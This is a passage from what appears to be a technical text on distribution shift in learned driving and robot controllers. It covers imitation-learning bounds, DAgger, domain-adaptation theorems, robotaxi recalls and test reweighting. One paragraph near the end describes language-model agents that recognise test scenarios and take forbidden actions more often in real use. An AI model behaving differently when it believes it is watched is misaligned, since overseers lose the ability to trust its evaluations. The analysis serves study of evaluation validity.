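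Operating conditions change over time, and only some of the changes recur. A detector trained in summer will encounter winter clothing within months, but a full year of recording would have included it. That recording would not include a type of scooter that goes on sale the year after, and it would go out of date if the town redesigned its junctions.

### When the controller causes the shift

Many of these shifts would also affect a fixed street camera, but a controller causes an additional one because its actions affect what it senses next. Ross and Bagnell (2010) studied this problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* for models that learn to copy an expert. Developers train and test such a model on situations the expert reached, but once the model is driving, it reaches situations through its own actions, including its mistakes.

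If the delivery vehicle drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb, where its human demonstrators rarely drove, the planner is more likely to make a second error, which takes the vehicle still further from the recorded driving. The operating distribution $Q$ therefore depends on the controller $f$ and changes slightly each time $f$ is retrained.

Ross and Bagnell put a limit on the damage. Let $e$ be the probability, averaged over the situations the expert reaches, that the model chooses a different action from the expert. Let each of $T$ steps cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost. Then

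$$J(\text{model}) \le J(\text{expert}) + eT^2$$

Until its first error, the model is in the same situations as the expert, so its chance of erring at any point in the run is at most $eT$. After an error, nothing in the training data limits how badly it behaves, so the run's total cost could be as high as $T$. Multiplying the two gives $eT^2$.

The bound is much tighter if the model has the low error rate in the situations its own actions lead to. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) shows that the extra cost is then at most $ueT$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the cost counts disagreements with the expert, $u$ is at most 1 and the bound becomes $eT$.

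If $e = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the first bound allows an extra cost of $0.001 \times 100^2 = 10$, and the second allows $0.001 \times 100 = 0.1$. Over 1,000 steps, the second bound is 1, but the first is 1,000, which is the highest cost possible, so it guarantees nothing.

These are upper limits. A vehicle that drifts slightly will often recover, so its extra cost may be far below 10. Quadratic growth does occur in some problems, though. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which each prediction in a sequence depends on the previous one. Its formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes for the same $e$ and $T$, nearly half the bound.

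The comparison between 10 and 0.1 also slightly overstates the second method's advantage, because $e$ stands for a different measurement in each bound. A model that errs once in 1,000 decisions on the expert's route may err much more often in the situations its own decisions lead to, and it may be hard to train one that doesn't. The advantage also disappears if $u$ is as large as $T$, which can happen when one wrong turn puts the vehicle somewhere even an expert can't recover from.

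Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to train on the model's own situations. The previous section's remedy for the planner stuck at a green light is one round of it. The full procedure is:

1. Train a model on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the model drive, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of them.
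4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, retrain, and return to step 2.

The expert can make some of the decisions in the early rounds, so that a poor first model does not fill the dataset with situations a better one would never reach. The expert supplies all the labels, but the model's decisions increasingly determine which situations arise. After a set number of rounds, the developers keep the version that performs best on validation.

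Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space, where a steering error can send the kart over the edge. A simple linear controller learned from coarse images to copy a human's steering. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Training only on more of the human's laps brought no improvement, because those laps were much alike and contained few recoveries. After 15 rounds, DAgger had produced a controller that never fell. A controller trained with an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which gradually mixes new models into the old one, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

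The same team trained controllers to play a Super Mario game, using a planning program as the expert. Controllers trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so recordings of its play did not show what to do right next to one. Controllers trained with DAgger also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert then supplied the right action, and they eventually learned to get free.

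Mistakes are more dangerous on a street than in either game, and DAgger needs an unfinished model to make them. The kart game put the kart back on the track after each fall, but a vehicle developer would have to use a simulator, which reproduces real driving imperfectly, or a safety driver who takes over before the most dangerous situations develop. With a safety driver, the data would lack the situations in which the vehicle most needs to know how to recover. DAgger's guarantee is also relative to the best model of the chosen type. If no model of that type can fit all the collected situations, more rounds will not produce a good one.

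### What unlabelled data can guarantee

DAgger depends on an expert who labels the new situations. A team entering a new town may have hours of video from its streets but no labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much such a team can conclude. Their theorem covers models that give yes-or-no answers, with a loss of 1 for each error. In the notation used earlier, where $P$ is the distribution behind the test and $Q$ the operating distribution, it holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

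$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{D} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2V\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}} + \lambda$$

The first term, $R_P(f)$, is the model's error rate on the old distribution, which a held-out test estimates.

The second term measures how different the two sets of inputs are for the type of model in use. Any two candidate models disagree at some rate on the old images and at some rate on the new ones, and $\tfrac{1}{2}\hat{D}$ is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair. It needs no labels, because it compares models with each other, not with the truth. Finding the largest gap exactly usually takes too much computation, so Ben-David and colleagues approximate such measures by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The term is close to 0 if the classifier does no better than guessing, and close to 1 if it separates the inputs perfectly, in which case the bound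 is useless. Day and night images are very easy to tell apart, so the bound may be useless for the delivery vehicle even if its detector works well in the dark.

The third term accounts for sampling error in the second. $m$ is the number of unlabelled examples from each distribution, and $V$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the type of model can fit. With $V = 1{,}000$, a million images from each distribution and $\delta = 0.05$, the term is still about 0.68. Networks with millions of adjustable numbers generally have a much larger $V$, which pushes the term above 1. For a modern detector, the theorem is therefore more useful for listing what can go wrong than for calculating an error rate.

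The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest value of $R_P(h) + R_Q(h)$ that any single model $h$ of the chosen type can achieve. It is small if one model could do well in both places. The proof shows how it enters. Call that best model $h^*$, and write $R_Q(f, h^*)$ for how often $f$ and $h^*$ disagree under $Q$. Leaving sampling error aside, so that $D$ is the true value that $\hat{D}$ estimates:

$$\begin{aligned} R_Q(f) &\le R_Q(h^*) + R_Q(f, h^*) \\ &\le R_Q(h^*) + R_P(f, h^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}D \\ &\le R_Q(h^*) + R_P(f) + R_P(h^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}D \end{aligned}$$

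The first line holds because $f$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. The second replaces the rate of disagreement on the new distribution with the rate on the old one, and these differ by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}D$. The third holds because two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The errors of $h^*$ on the two distributions add up to $\lambda$.

One of those errors, $R_Q(h^*)$, is an error rate in operation. Measuring it requires the correct answers in operation, but unlabelled video supplies only the inputs, so it can fail to reveal even a complete failure. Suppose the model judges whether 28 mph is legal on a given street, and the town's new speed limit changes the right answer from yes to no everywhere. The streets look the same, so $\tfrac{1}{2}D$ is zero. The old model made no errors under the old rule, but all its answers are now wrong.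 Only $\lambda$ reflects this failure. It equals 1 because any answer that is right under one rule is wrong under the other.

Assuming covariate shift rules out a change of this kind, but it does not guarantee success on the new distribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that any learning method without labels from that distribution can fail even when covariate shift holds and either the inputs look similar in both distributions or $\lambda$ is small.

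One of their examples, with numbers chosen here, places 2,000 points along a line. The points alternate between training, where the answer is 0, and operation, where the answer is 1. The answer for a given input never changes, so this is covariate shift. Any stretch of the line contains almost the same share of each set, so $\tfrac{1}{2}D$ is only 0.001 for models that split the line at a single threshold. But a model that answers 0 everywhere gets every training point right and every operating point wrong. The best single threshold has a $\lambda$ of 0.999. The example is contrived, but the team could not detect the problem from the labelled training points and the unlabelled operating points.

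The same paper examines the popular fix of giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. It finds pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, but the fix greatly helps in one and does serious damage in the other.

In practice, teams judge from knowledge of the task whether $\lambda$ is likely to be small. Assuming so seems reasonable for pedestrians by day and night, since a person can label both by the same rule, but less reasonable for a new country with different traffic laws. Teams can instead label some operating data. With 500 independent labelled examples and an error rate of about 2 per cent, they would know $R_Q(f)$ to within roughly 1.2 percentage points without needing the bound. That works for common conditions, but 500 examples may include none of the rare ones.

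### Failures on the road

An investigator needs evidence about both the training data and the conditions on the road to show that a distribution shift caused a failure in service. Several well-known failures have other explanations, although engineers sometimes describe any failure in service as a distribution shift.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. According to Smart Cities Dive, its label for her kept changing between "vehicle", "pedestrian" and "other", and it recognised an emergency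 only 1.2 seconds before impact. A vehicle travelling at 45 mph covers about 113 metres in 5.6 seconds and needs about 29 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s², so the sensors detected her in ample time.

Conditions were ordinary. The road was dry and lit, and the vehicle was on its second loop of an established test route. Pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk are foreseeable in a city, but Smart Cities Dive reports that Uber had not programmed the system to react to jaywalkers. The design also ruled out emergency braking to soften a collision and relied on the human operator, who was looking towards her phone. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

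This is mainly a design omission, made worse by a failure of supervision. The unstable label might also reflect a shortage of training examples of people pushing bicycles at night, but the NTSB did not list training data as a probable cause or contributing factor. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber's claim is consistent with either new data or new rules.

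The robotaxi cases since then come from recalls, in which a manufacturer notifies the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) of a safety defect. The repair for a robotaxi is often a software update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* concerns Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. On 22 September 2025, one of its vehicles slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The recall covers software releases from 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, that of 5 November.

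Those dates suggest that the problem came from a change in the controller rather than in road conditions. School buses were common long before August 2025, and a defect confined to certain releases looks like a regression, where an update breaks something that used to work. However, many American schools reopen in August, so Waymo's vehicles would have started to meet more school buses at about the same time. The dates alone can't rule out that this exposed an older weakness. But if Waymo correctly identified the range of affected releases, the earlier software did not have the defect, and the update is the better explanation.

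Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May 2026 after robotaxis drove onto flooded roads. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that on 20 April an empty robotaxi drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio during heavy rain, and the water swept it away. Another empty Waymo had needed rescue from high water in the city on 4 April.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that, on faster roads, the Waymo vehicle "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that may be impassable. At least in the cases the recall describes, the vehicle detected the flood, and the fault lay in the decision that followed. Adding more images of floods to the detector's training set would not have corrected that decision, whether a written rule or a learned planner made it. Waymo first limited where its vehicles could go in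 bad weather, in effect narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) while it worked on the controller. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the company changed its weather controls and maps on the day of the April incident.

A June 2026 Waymo recall more closely resembles a data gap. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) reports 3,871 affected vehicles. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* adds that vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo took its vehicles off freeways while it prepared an update to detect and avoid entering construction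 zones.

The planned update suggests that the system did not reliably recognise construction zones, as one would expect if its training data contained too few of them. These zones vary a great deal, can make a stored map wrong overnight, and are rare in ordinary driving. Waymo says it provides over half a million trips a week, so the 13 known incidents are a tiny fraction of its journeys, and a large test of typical trips could easily have included none. However, the data gap is only inferred from the planned update. The vehicles might have recognised the signs correctly but given too much weight to the map.

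Closed roads were a problem again in November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Police hand signals are older than robotaxis, so the second failure is hard to attribute to a change in the environment. If the training data contained few officers, a model could learn to go on green even when an officer signals it to stop, which would be a data gap. If the detector recognised the officer, a planner with no rule that an officer overrides a light could still follow the light, which would be a design omission. The vehicle would pull away in both cases, so Waymo would have to examine the data and the software to know which to repair.

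## Why a good held-out score does not establish performance in operation

The delivery vehicle's developers have recorded tens of thousands of trips and set 10,000 aside at random for a final test. They replay each one through the finished controller, and a run fails if the controller plans a path too close to a person or an object. The random choice has carried the collection's shortage of nights into the test, so 95 per cent of the test runs took place by day, while 40 per cent of the runs in service will be at night. The controller fails 0.1 per cent of the day runs and 4 per cent of the night runs. In the earlier notation, its failure rates in the test and in service are

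$$\begin{aligned} R_P &= 0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.04 = 0.00295 \\ R_Q &= 0.60 \times 0.001 + 0.40 \times 0.04 = 0.0166 \end{aligned}$$

or 0.295 and 1.66 per cent.

Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describe a military example. Testers try out a targeting system on land in a temperate zone, and the navy then uses it at sea in the tropics or near deserts, where dust clouds that were rare in the test may be common. They conclude that held-out data give at best an optimistic estimate of the error. That is a little too strong, since a vehicle tested mostly at night and used mostly by day would perform better in use than in testing. But easy conditions are usually the easiest to record, so the test tends to overstate the system's performance in operation.

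Choosing the model with the best test score also makes that score likely to overstate the model's performance. Suppose a team trains 20 models that all have a true error rate of 2 per cent, and tests each on a separate set of 10,000 examples. The lowest measured error rate will be about 1.74 per cent on average, through luck alone. The effect is smaller if all the models are tested on the same examples, because they tend to fail on the same ones, but it grows as the team keeps using one test set to choose between models.

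### Reweighting the test

If the developers know how often each condition occurs in operation, they can correct the average. Importance weighting multiplies each test result by $w = q/p$, where $q$ is the condition's share of operation and $p$ its share of the test. A day run gets a weight of $0.60/0.95 = 0.63$ and a night run gets $0.40/0.05 = 8$. The weighted estimate from $n$ runs is

$$\hat{R}_Q(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i L_i$$

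where $L_i$ is 1 if run $i$ failed and 0 otherwise. On average, each condition contributes $p \times (q/p) = q$ times its failure rate, which is its contribution in service. At the stated rates, the test produces about 9.5 failures by day, which count as 6, and 20 at night, which count as 160. Together they make 166 failures in 10,000 runs, or 1.66 per cent.

The price is precision. A common measure of it is the effective sample size:

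$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{10{,}000^2}{9{,}500 \times 0.63^2 + 500 \times 8^2} \approx 2{,}800$$

A direct calculation of the variance shows that the 10,000 weighted runs are about as informative as 1,300 runs drawn from operation, with a 95 per cent margin of roughly 0.7 percentage points either way. The formula gives about 2,800 runs, which is too high because it treats every run as equally uncertain, while nearly all the failures here occur in the few runs with large weights. Almost the whole estimate depends on 20 failures at night. If the developers had made 8,000 of the 10,000 runs at night, the margin would have been about 0.2 points.

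The effective sample shrinks further as the conditions become more specific. Suppose only ten of the 500 night runs were on unlit lanes, but such runs will make up 20 per cent of operation. Each of the ten then has a weight of 200, and the effective sample size for the whole test drops to about 240.

Finding $q$ can also be hard. The operator's timetable may give the share of night runs, but it won't show how often the vehicle will meet low sun or children on scooters. The National Academies suggest a way to handle this. Their proposed new safety benchmarks would divide a task into scenarios and require the risk to stay below a limit across a range of scenario frequencies. If the share of night runs could be anywhere from 30 to 60 per cent, the vehicle's failure rate could be anywhere from 1.27 to 2.44 per cent, and a cautious developer would claim no better than 2.44 per cent.

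### Conditions missing from the test

Now let snow make up 1 per cent of operation and none of the test. The weight for snow would be $0.01/0$, which is undefined, and there are no snow runs to multiply by it anyway. If the other 99 per cent of operation keeps the same mix of day and night, and $s$ is the unknown failure rate in snow, the overall rate is

$$0.99 \times 0.0166 + 0.01 \times s$$

Since $s$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the data are consistent with any overall rate from about 1.64 to 2.64 per cent. Even a million more runs without snow would not narrow this range, because it does not come from sampling error.

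If a share $u$ of operation is missing from the test, the overall failure rate is uncertain by $u$. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 from the test alone, a developer would have to test more than 99.99 per cent of operation. Engineers can usually reduce this uncertainty by reasoning about the missing condition. They might argue, for example, that the vehicle slows to walking pace in snow and so fails on at most one run in ten there. That would cap the overall rate at 1.74 per cent, but the cap would depend on the argument about speed and would be wrong if the vehicle failed to detect the snow.

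### Places the model has already seen

Test data can also be too similar to the training data in ways that a table of conditions does not show. When developers split recordings at random, a test scene may come from the same stretch of road as a training scene. A model fitted to the details of that road then has an advantage that it would lack in a new place.

Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, measured this advantage on NAVSIMv1, a standard benchmark for models that plan a path directly from sensor data. They found that 89.6 per cent of its test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They divided the benchmark's four cities into separate regions for training and testing, which cut the overlap to 0.2 per cent, and retrained four models on the new split. They scored the original and retrained versions of each model on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither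 version had trained on. The benchmark's score runs to 100 and penalises leaving the road, collisions, near misses and slow progress.

| Model | Inputs | Trained on original split | Trained on separate regions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Cameras and lidar | 87.5 | 81.4 | −6.1 |
| LTF | Cameras | 81.0 | 77.2 | −3.8 |
| DrivoR | Cameras | 93.2 | 89.7 | −3.4 |
| Ego-MLP | The vehicle's own motion | 64.3 | 62.8 | −1.5 |

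Ego-MLP has no sensors and can't recognise a place, so its drop in score roughly indicates how much of the drop comes from other differences between the training sets. The rest seems to come from models remembering places. DiffusionDrive's two versions differed by 6.9 points where a training drive in the original split had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, and by 0.7 points elsewhere. The version trained on the original split also mapped roads hidden from its sensors almost as accurately as visible ones. Most of the lost points come from scenes where the model fails outright. For DiffusionDrive, the share of these scenes rose from 5.4 to 10.6 per cent.

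Scoring each version on its own split's test set, the usual way of reporting results, would have hidden much of this. When Poh and colleagues did so, LTF lost only 0.3 points and Ego-MLP gained 2.3, because the two test sets contain different scenes.

Löwens and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion after they removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop in DrivoR's score on a harder version of the benchmark, part of which uses computer-generated views from positions off the recorded path. Poh and colleagues also removed Pittsburgh, but they tested DiffusionDrive and LTF on recorded scenes, where both models lost about 11 points. The sensorless model lost 3.3 points, so part of the drop has a cause other than remembered roads. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the models and scenes differ. It is still unknown how much remembering a road helps a vehicle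 that has left the recorded path.

When the training and test data include the same streets, a model can score well partly by remembering them. Whether this makes the score misleading depends on where the vehicle will work. A delivery vehicle that returns to the streets it trained on can benefit from remembering them, at least until road works change the layout. If the operator expands to a second town, the score will be too high an estimate of the vehicle's performance there.

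### Failures that recordings cannot contain

The delivery vehicle's test replays recorded trips, so it also leaves out whatever would follow the controller's own mistakes. Ross and Bagnell's bound allows for large losses from the consequences of such mistakes, and a recent robot experiment indicates how large these losses can be in practice.

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) used between 12 and 200 human demonstrations to train four types of model to make a low-cost robot arm pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. He scored 82 trained versions on 25 held-out demonstrations by measuring how far each model's actions differed from the human's, then compared these scores with the results of 930 attempts on the real arm.

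The ranking of model types by held-out error was nearly the reverse of their ranking by success in real attempts. The type with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts, and in 96 per cent of its attempts the arm never left its resting position. Held-out demonstrations can't contain this failure, because the human always moved. The cause resembles that of the planner stuck at a green light. These models had trained on demonstrations that began with a pause. When Cowling cut the pauses from the training data, success in matched comparisons rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70, but the held-out scores did not reflect the improvement.

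Part of the reversal comes from the way Cowling measured error, because some models had to predict further ahead than others, which is harder. SmolVLA and π0.5 predicted over the same number of steps, and with 200 demonstrations their held-out errors were almost equal, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38 per cent of its attempts and π0.5 in 73 per cent. Among attempts in which the arm started moving, the rates were 71 and 73 per cent. The held-out errors were therefore a good guide to how the models compared once the arm was moving, but they did not show that SmolVLA would fail to start more often.

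This is a small study of one arm and one task, by a single author at a robotics company. The room was dimmer than during the demonstrations, which may have caused some of the failures. The study's main finding nevertheless agrees with work on driving. *LaWanle* (2026), a paper on why driving models fail at simple turns, notes that replayed and closed-loop tests rank planners differently on another large benchmark. It also cites a closed-loop test of 28 kinds of dangerous event, in which improvements on recorded driving did not reliably carry over. The best of 20 learned planners succeeded in 62 per cent of cases, and a rule-based planner in 81 per cent.

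### How much evidence rare failures need

Suppose the developers overcome all of this and can draw independent test runs from the operating distribution itself. They still need enough runs to say anything about rare failures. If the true failure rate is $r$, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is

$$(1 - r)^n \approx e^{-rn}$$

If a system fails at a rate of $r$ per run, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs falls to 5 per cent when $rn$ is about 3. After $n$ runs without a failure, the developers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about $3/n$. For ten thousand runs, this bound is 0.03 per cent. If one of the $n$ runs fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$.

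The rule also shows how much a few runs in a missing condition can help. If the vehicle completed 100 independent runs in snow without failing, the rule would put its failure rate in snow below about 3 per cent. The range of overall rates would shrink from 1.64–2.64 per cent to 1.64–1.67 per cent, leaving aside the uncertainty in the day and night rates. No number of further runs on dry summer afternoons would narrow the range as much.

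Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, applied the same reasoning to American roads, where human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to support three different claims:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, after no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
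| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Showing that the rate is 20% lower would require about 11 billion miles. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the first distance and about 500 years to cover the second. Google's fleet covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test driving alone.

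Fleets have since grown, which weakens the argument that the driving would take too long. If the average trip were five miles, Waymo's half a million trips a week would total 130 million miles a year, or 275 million miles in about two years. But most of those miles come after release, when the public is already exposed to the risk, so the conclusion about evidence before release still stands. It applies more strongly to the much lower failure rates that some safety standards require.

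The fatality rate for human drivers is an average over a particular mix of driving conditions and vehicles, including country roads, icy nights and motorcycles. A robotaxi fleet that operates on city streets in mild weather could have a lower rate and still be less safe than a human driver on the same streets. The human rate also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock report that it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

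Runs are also seldom independent. Suppose the delivery vehicle makes its 10,000 clean runs over 50 evenings, and one kind of failure happens only in fog. Fog usually affects a whole evening, so the relevant $n$ is closer to 50 than to 10,000, and the upper bound on the share of evenings with such failures is about 6 per cent. Poh and colleagues allowed for the same problem by resampling whole drives instead of single scenes when they calculated their margins of error.

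### New software and new cities

The $3/n$ rule assumes that all $n$ runs tested the same controller under the same conditions. This assumption fails if the controller's software is updated between runs or if some of the runs take place in a new city.

If a fleet has driven 275 million miles without a death, split equally between ten software versions, the current version has driven only 27.5 million of them. Those miles support an upper bound on its death rate of about 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate. The older miles can still count as evidence if the update only changed the passenger display. But if the developers retrained the planner, it may respond differently to any situation, and the older miles count only as far as someone can show that the relevant behaviour is unchanged. For example, miles on Waymo's earlier software could not have exposed the school-bus defect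 if the company identified the affected releases correctly. Kalra and Paddock note that as vehicles improve, confirming each change in performance statistically will take many millions of miles.

When a fleet starts driving in a new city, its existing record covers the same software but includes no miles there, just as it included no miles in snow in the earlier calculation. After 10 million miles in the new city without a death, the local record would support an upper bound of 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate. Developers can argue that the old record applies because the roads, traffic laws and weather are similar. That argument is reasonable for many pairs of American cities, but it depends on a judgement about which differences affect the controller.

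Kroll and Berzins warn about relying on a clean record. Operators who depart slightly from the tested conditions without a failure may come to accept such departures as normal, and the record then hides how close the system has come to failing.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Retraining is a particular concern because two models with the same held-out score can behave very differently on other data. Two of the vehicle's candidate detectors could both score 99.4 per cent even if only one had learned the zebra-crossing shortcut described earlier, and the developers couldn't tell from the score which one had.

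*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its usual name. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models with about the same held-out performance. The paper distinguishes this from cases in which the training data favor the wrong rule, where every trained model should learn the same defect. An underspecified procedure may be able to produce a good model, but nothing in the procedure favors that model over the others, so which one it produces is more or less arbitrary.

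Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on the same images with the same settings. They varied only the random seed, a number that determines the arbitrary choices in training, such as the network's starting values. The copies performed almost identically on the held-out images, with an average accuracy of 75.9 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. When the researchers made the images heavily pixelated, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The held-out scores did not reliably predict which copies would classify the corrupted images more accurately.

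Their medical example is closer to a vehicle developer's problem. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease again differed only in their random seeds. In a comparison of two of them, the relationship between confidence and accuracy was nearly the same in both models for each camera type in the training data, but clearly different for a new type. A team that fits a new camera to its vehicle might find a similar difference between its models, and the old held-out score would not have helped it choose between them.

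Recent models with nearly equal held-out scores can still perform very differently on other data. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech-recognition model six times, changing only the random seed. The six versions' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out speech from the same source as the adaptation data, and by up to 8.57 points on another collection of recordings. The version with the lowest error on the held-out speech had the highest error on the other collection.

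Ginjala and colleagues also tested whether more data would help. Going from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech made the gap in error rates between ethnic groups, their main measure of unequal treatment, vary more from seed to seed. Going to 960 hours, with more varied recordings, reduced the seed's influence on most measures but did not eliminate it. These results come from one family of models, adapted from an existing version rather than trained from scratch, and the researchers could not fully separate the effects of quantity and variety.

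Cowling compared four versions of SmolVLA trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds. Their held-out errors were within about 1 per cent of each other. On the real robot, however, the arm started moving in 2 of ten attempts with one version, and in 3, 6 and 10 of ten with the others. Ten attempts per version is a small sample, but across all the training-set sizes tested, the seeds differed by more than chance would readily explain.

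A company can test the one model it deploys under new conditions, but the result applies only to that model. A developer who retrains the detector has to repeat those tests even if its held-out score hasn't changed. Comparisons between designs also need more evidence. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that variation between seeds increases the difference needed to claim that one medical-imaging model is better than another.

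Held-out scores remain useful for rejecting models. In Cowling's study, each type of model had lower held-out error and succeeded more often in practice with 200 demonstrations than with 12. Poh and colleagues' four driving models ranked in the same order once the overlap was removed. A detector that misses a tenth of the pedestrians in familiar scenes needs more work, however it performs in unfamiliar ones.

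### Agents that can recognise a test

For language-model agents, which act by reading text and operating software, being tested can itself be a condition that differs from operation. A test scenario may contain invented company names, unusually tidy files or a temptation placed too conveniently, and an agent that picks up on such signs may behave differently from the way it would in real use. Training may have linked certain responses to text that looks like a test, so the difference doesn't require any intention to deceive. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent takes a forbidden action in 0.1 per cent of the tasks it treats as tests and 2 per cent of those it treats as real. If it recognises 90 per cent of the test tasks, its measured rate is 0.29 per cent. If it mistakes only 5 per cent of real tasks for tests, its rate in service is 1.9 per cent. The arithmetic is the same as for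 day and night, but a tester can look up whether a run took place in the dark and usually can't be sure whether an agent took a task for a test. Without that information the tester can't reweight the results reliably, and running more tasks of the same kind would only measure the 0.29 per cent more precisely.

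## Testing a controller under deliberate shifts

To find out how the delivery vehicle behaves in unfamiliar conditions, its developers have to create those conditions and test it in them. Lohn argued for such tests in 2020, saying that trained models were too unreliable for safety-critical work even on familiar data, and that certifiers also needed to know how quickly the models got worse on unfamiliar data.

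### Error rates and safety integrity levels

Safety standards sort functions into levels according to how much harm a failure could do. The stricter the level, the less often the function may fail. The general industrial standard, IEC 61508, calls these safety integrity levels. Lohn compared the approximate limits in several industries:

| Standard | Strictest level, failures per hour | Least strict level with a limit |
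|---|---|---|
| Aviation software (DO-178C) | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-3}$ |
| Road vehicles (ISO 26262) | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| General industrial (IEC 61508) | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-5}$ |

The best image classifiers of 2020 gave the right label to just under 90 per cent of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection. A camera system that classifies ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour. To fail no more than once in 1,000 hours, the loosest limit in the table, it would need an accuracy of

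$$1 - \frac{10^{-3}}{36{,}000} \approx 0.99999997$$

At 88 per cent accuracy, it would make 4,320 errors an hour. The loosest limit for road vehicles is a thousand times stricter still.

This calculation is too pessimistic because it counts every wrong label as a failure of the whole system. A vehicle's camera captures a pedestrian in many frames, and the vehicle may also have lidar. Lohn points out that a system can be more reliable than its parts, and that car makers may build a function of the strictest safety level from two independent components of a lower one. But independence is hard to achieve with images. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 1 per cent of frames, and the misses are independent, it will miss ten frames in a row once in $10^{20}$ attempts. If a dark coat causes the misses, the detector is likely to miss the pedestrian in the tenth frame for the same reason as in the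 first, and the chance of missing all ten may be close to 1 per cent.

The limits are also only a rough guide, because the aviation and US military standards both warn against treating software failures like random hardware faults. Even so, the gap is many orders of magnitude, and it remains wide for learned controllers. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a recent robot-arm policy (a model that turns observations into actions) succeeded in 96.75 per cent of attempts on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household tasks, which is about one failure in 31 attempts. IEC 61508 also has per-use limits for equipment that is used only occasionally, and this policy would meet only the loosest, one failure in ten.

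### Lohn's experiment

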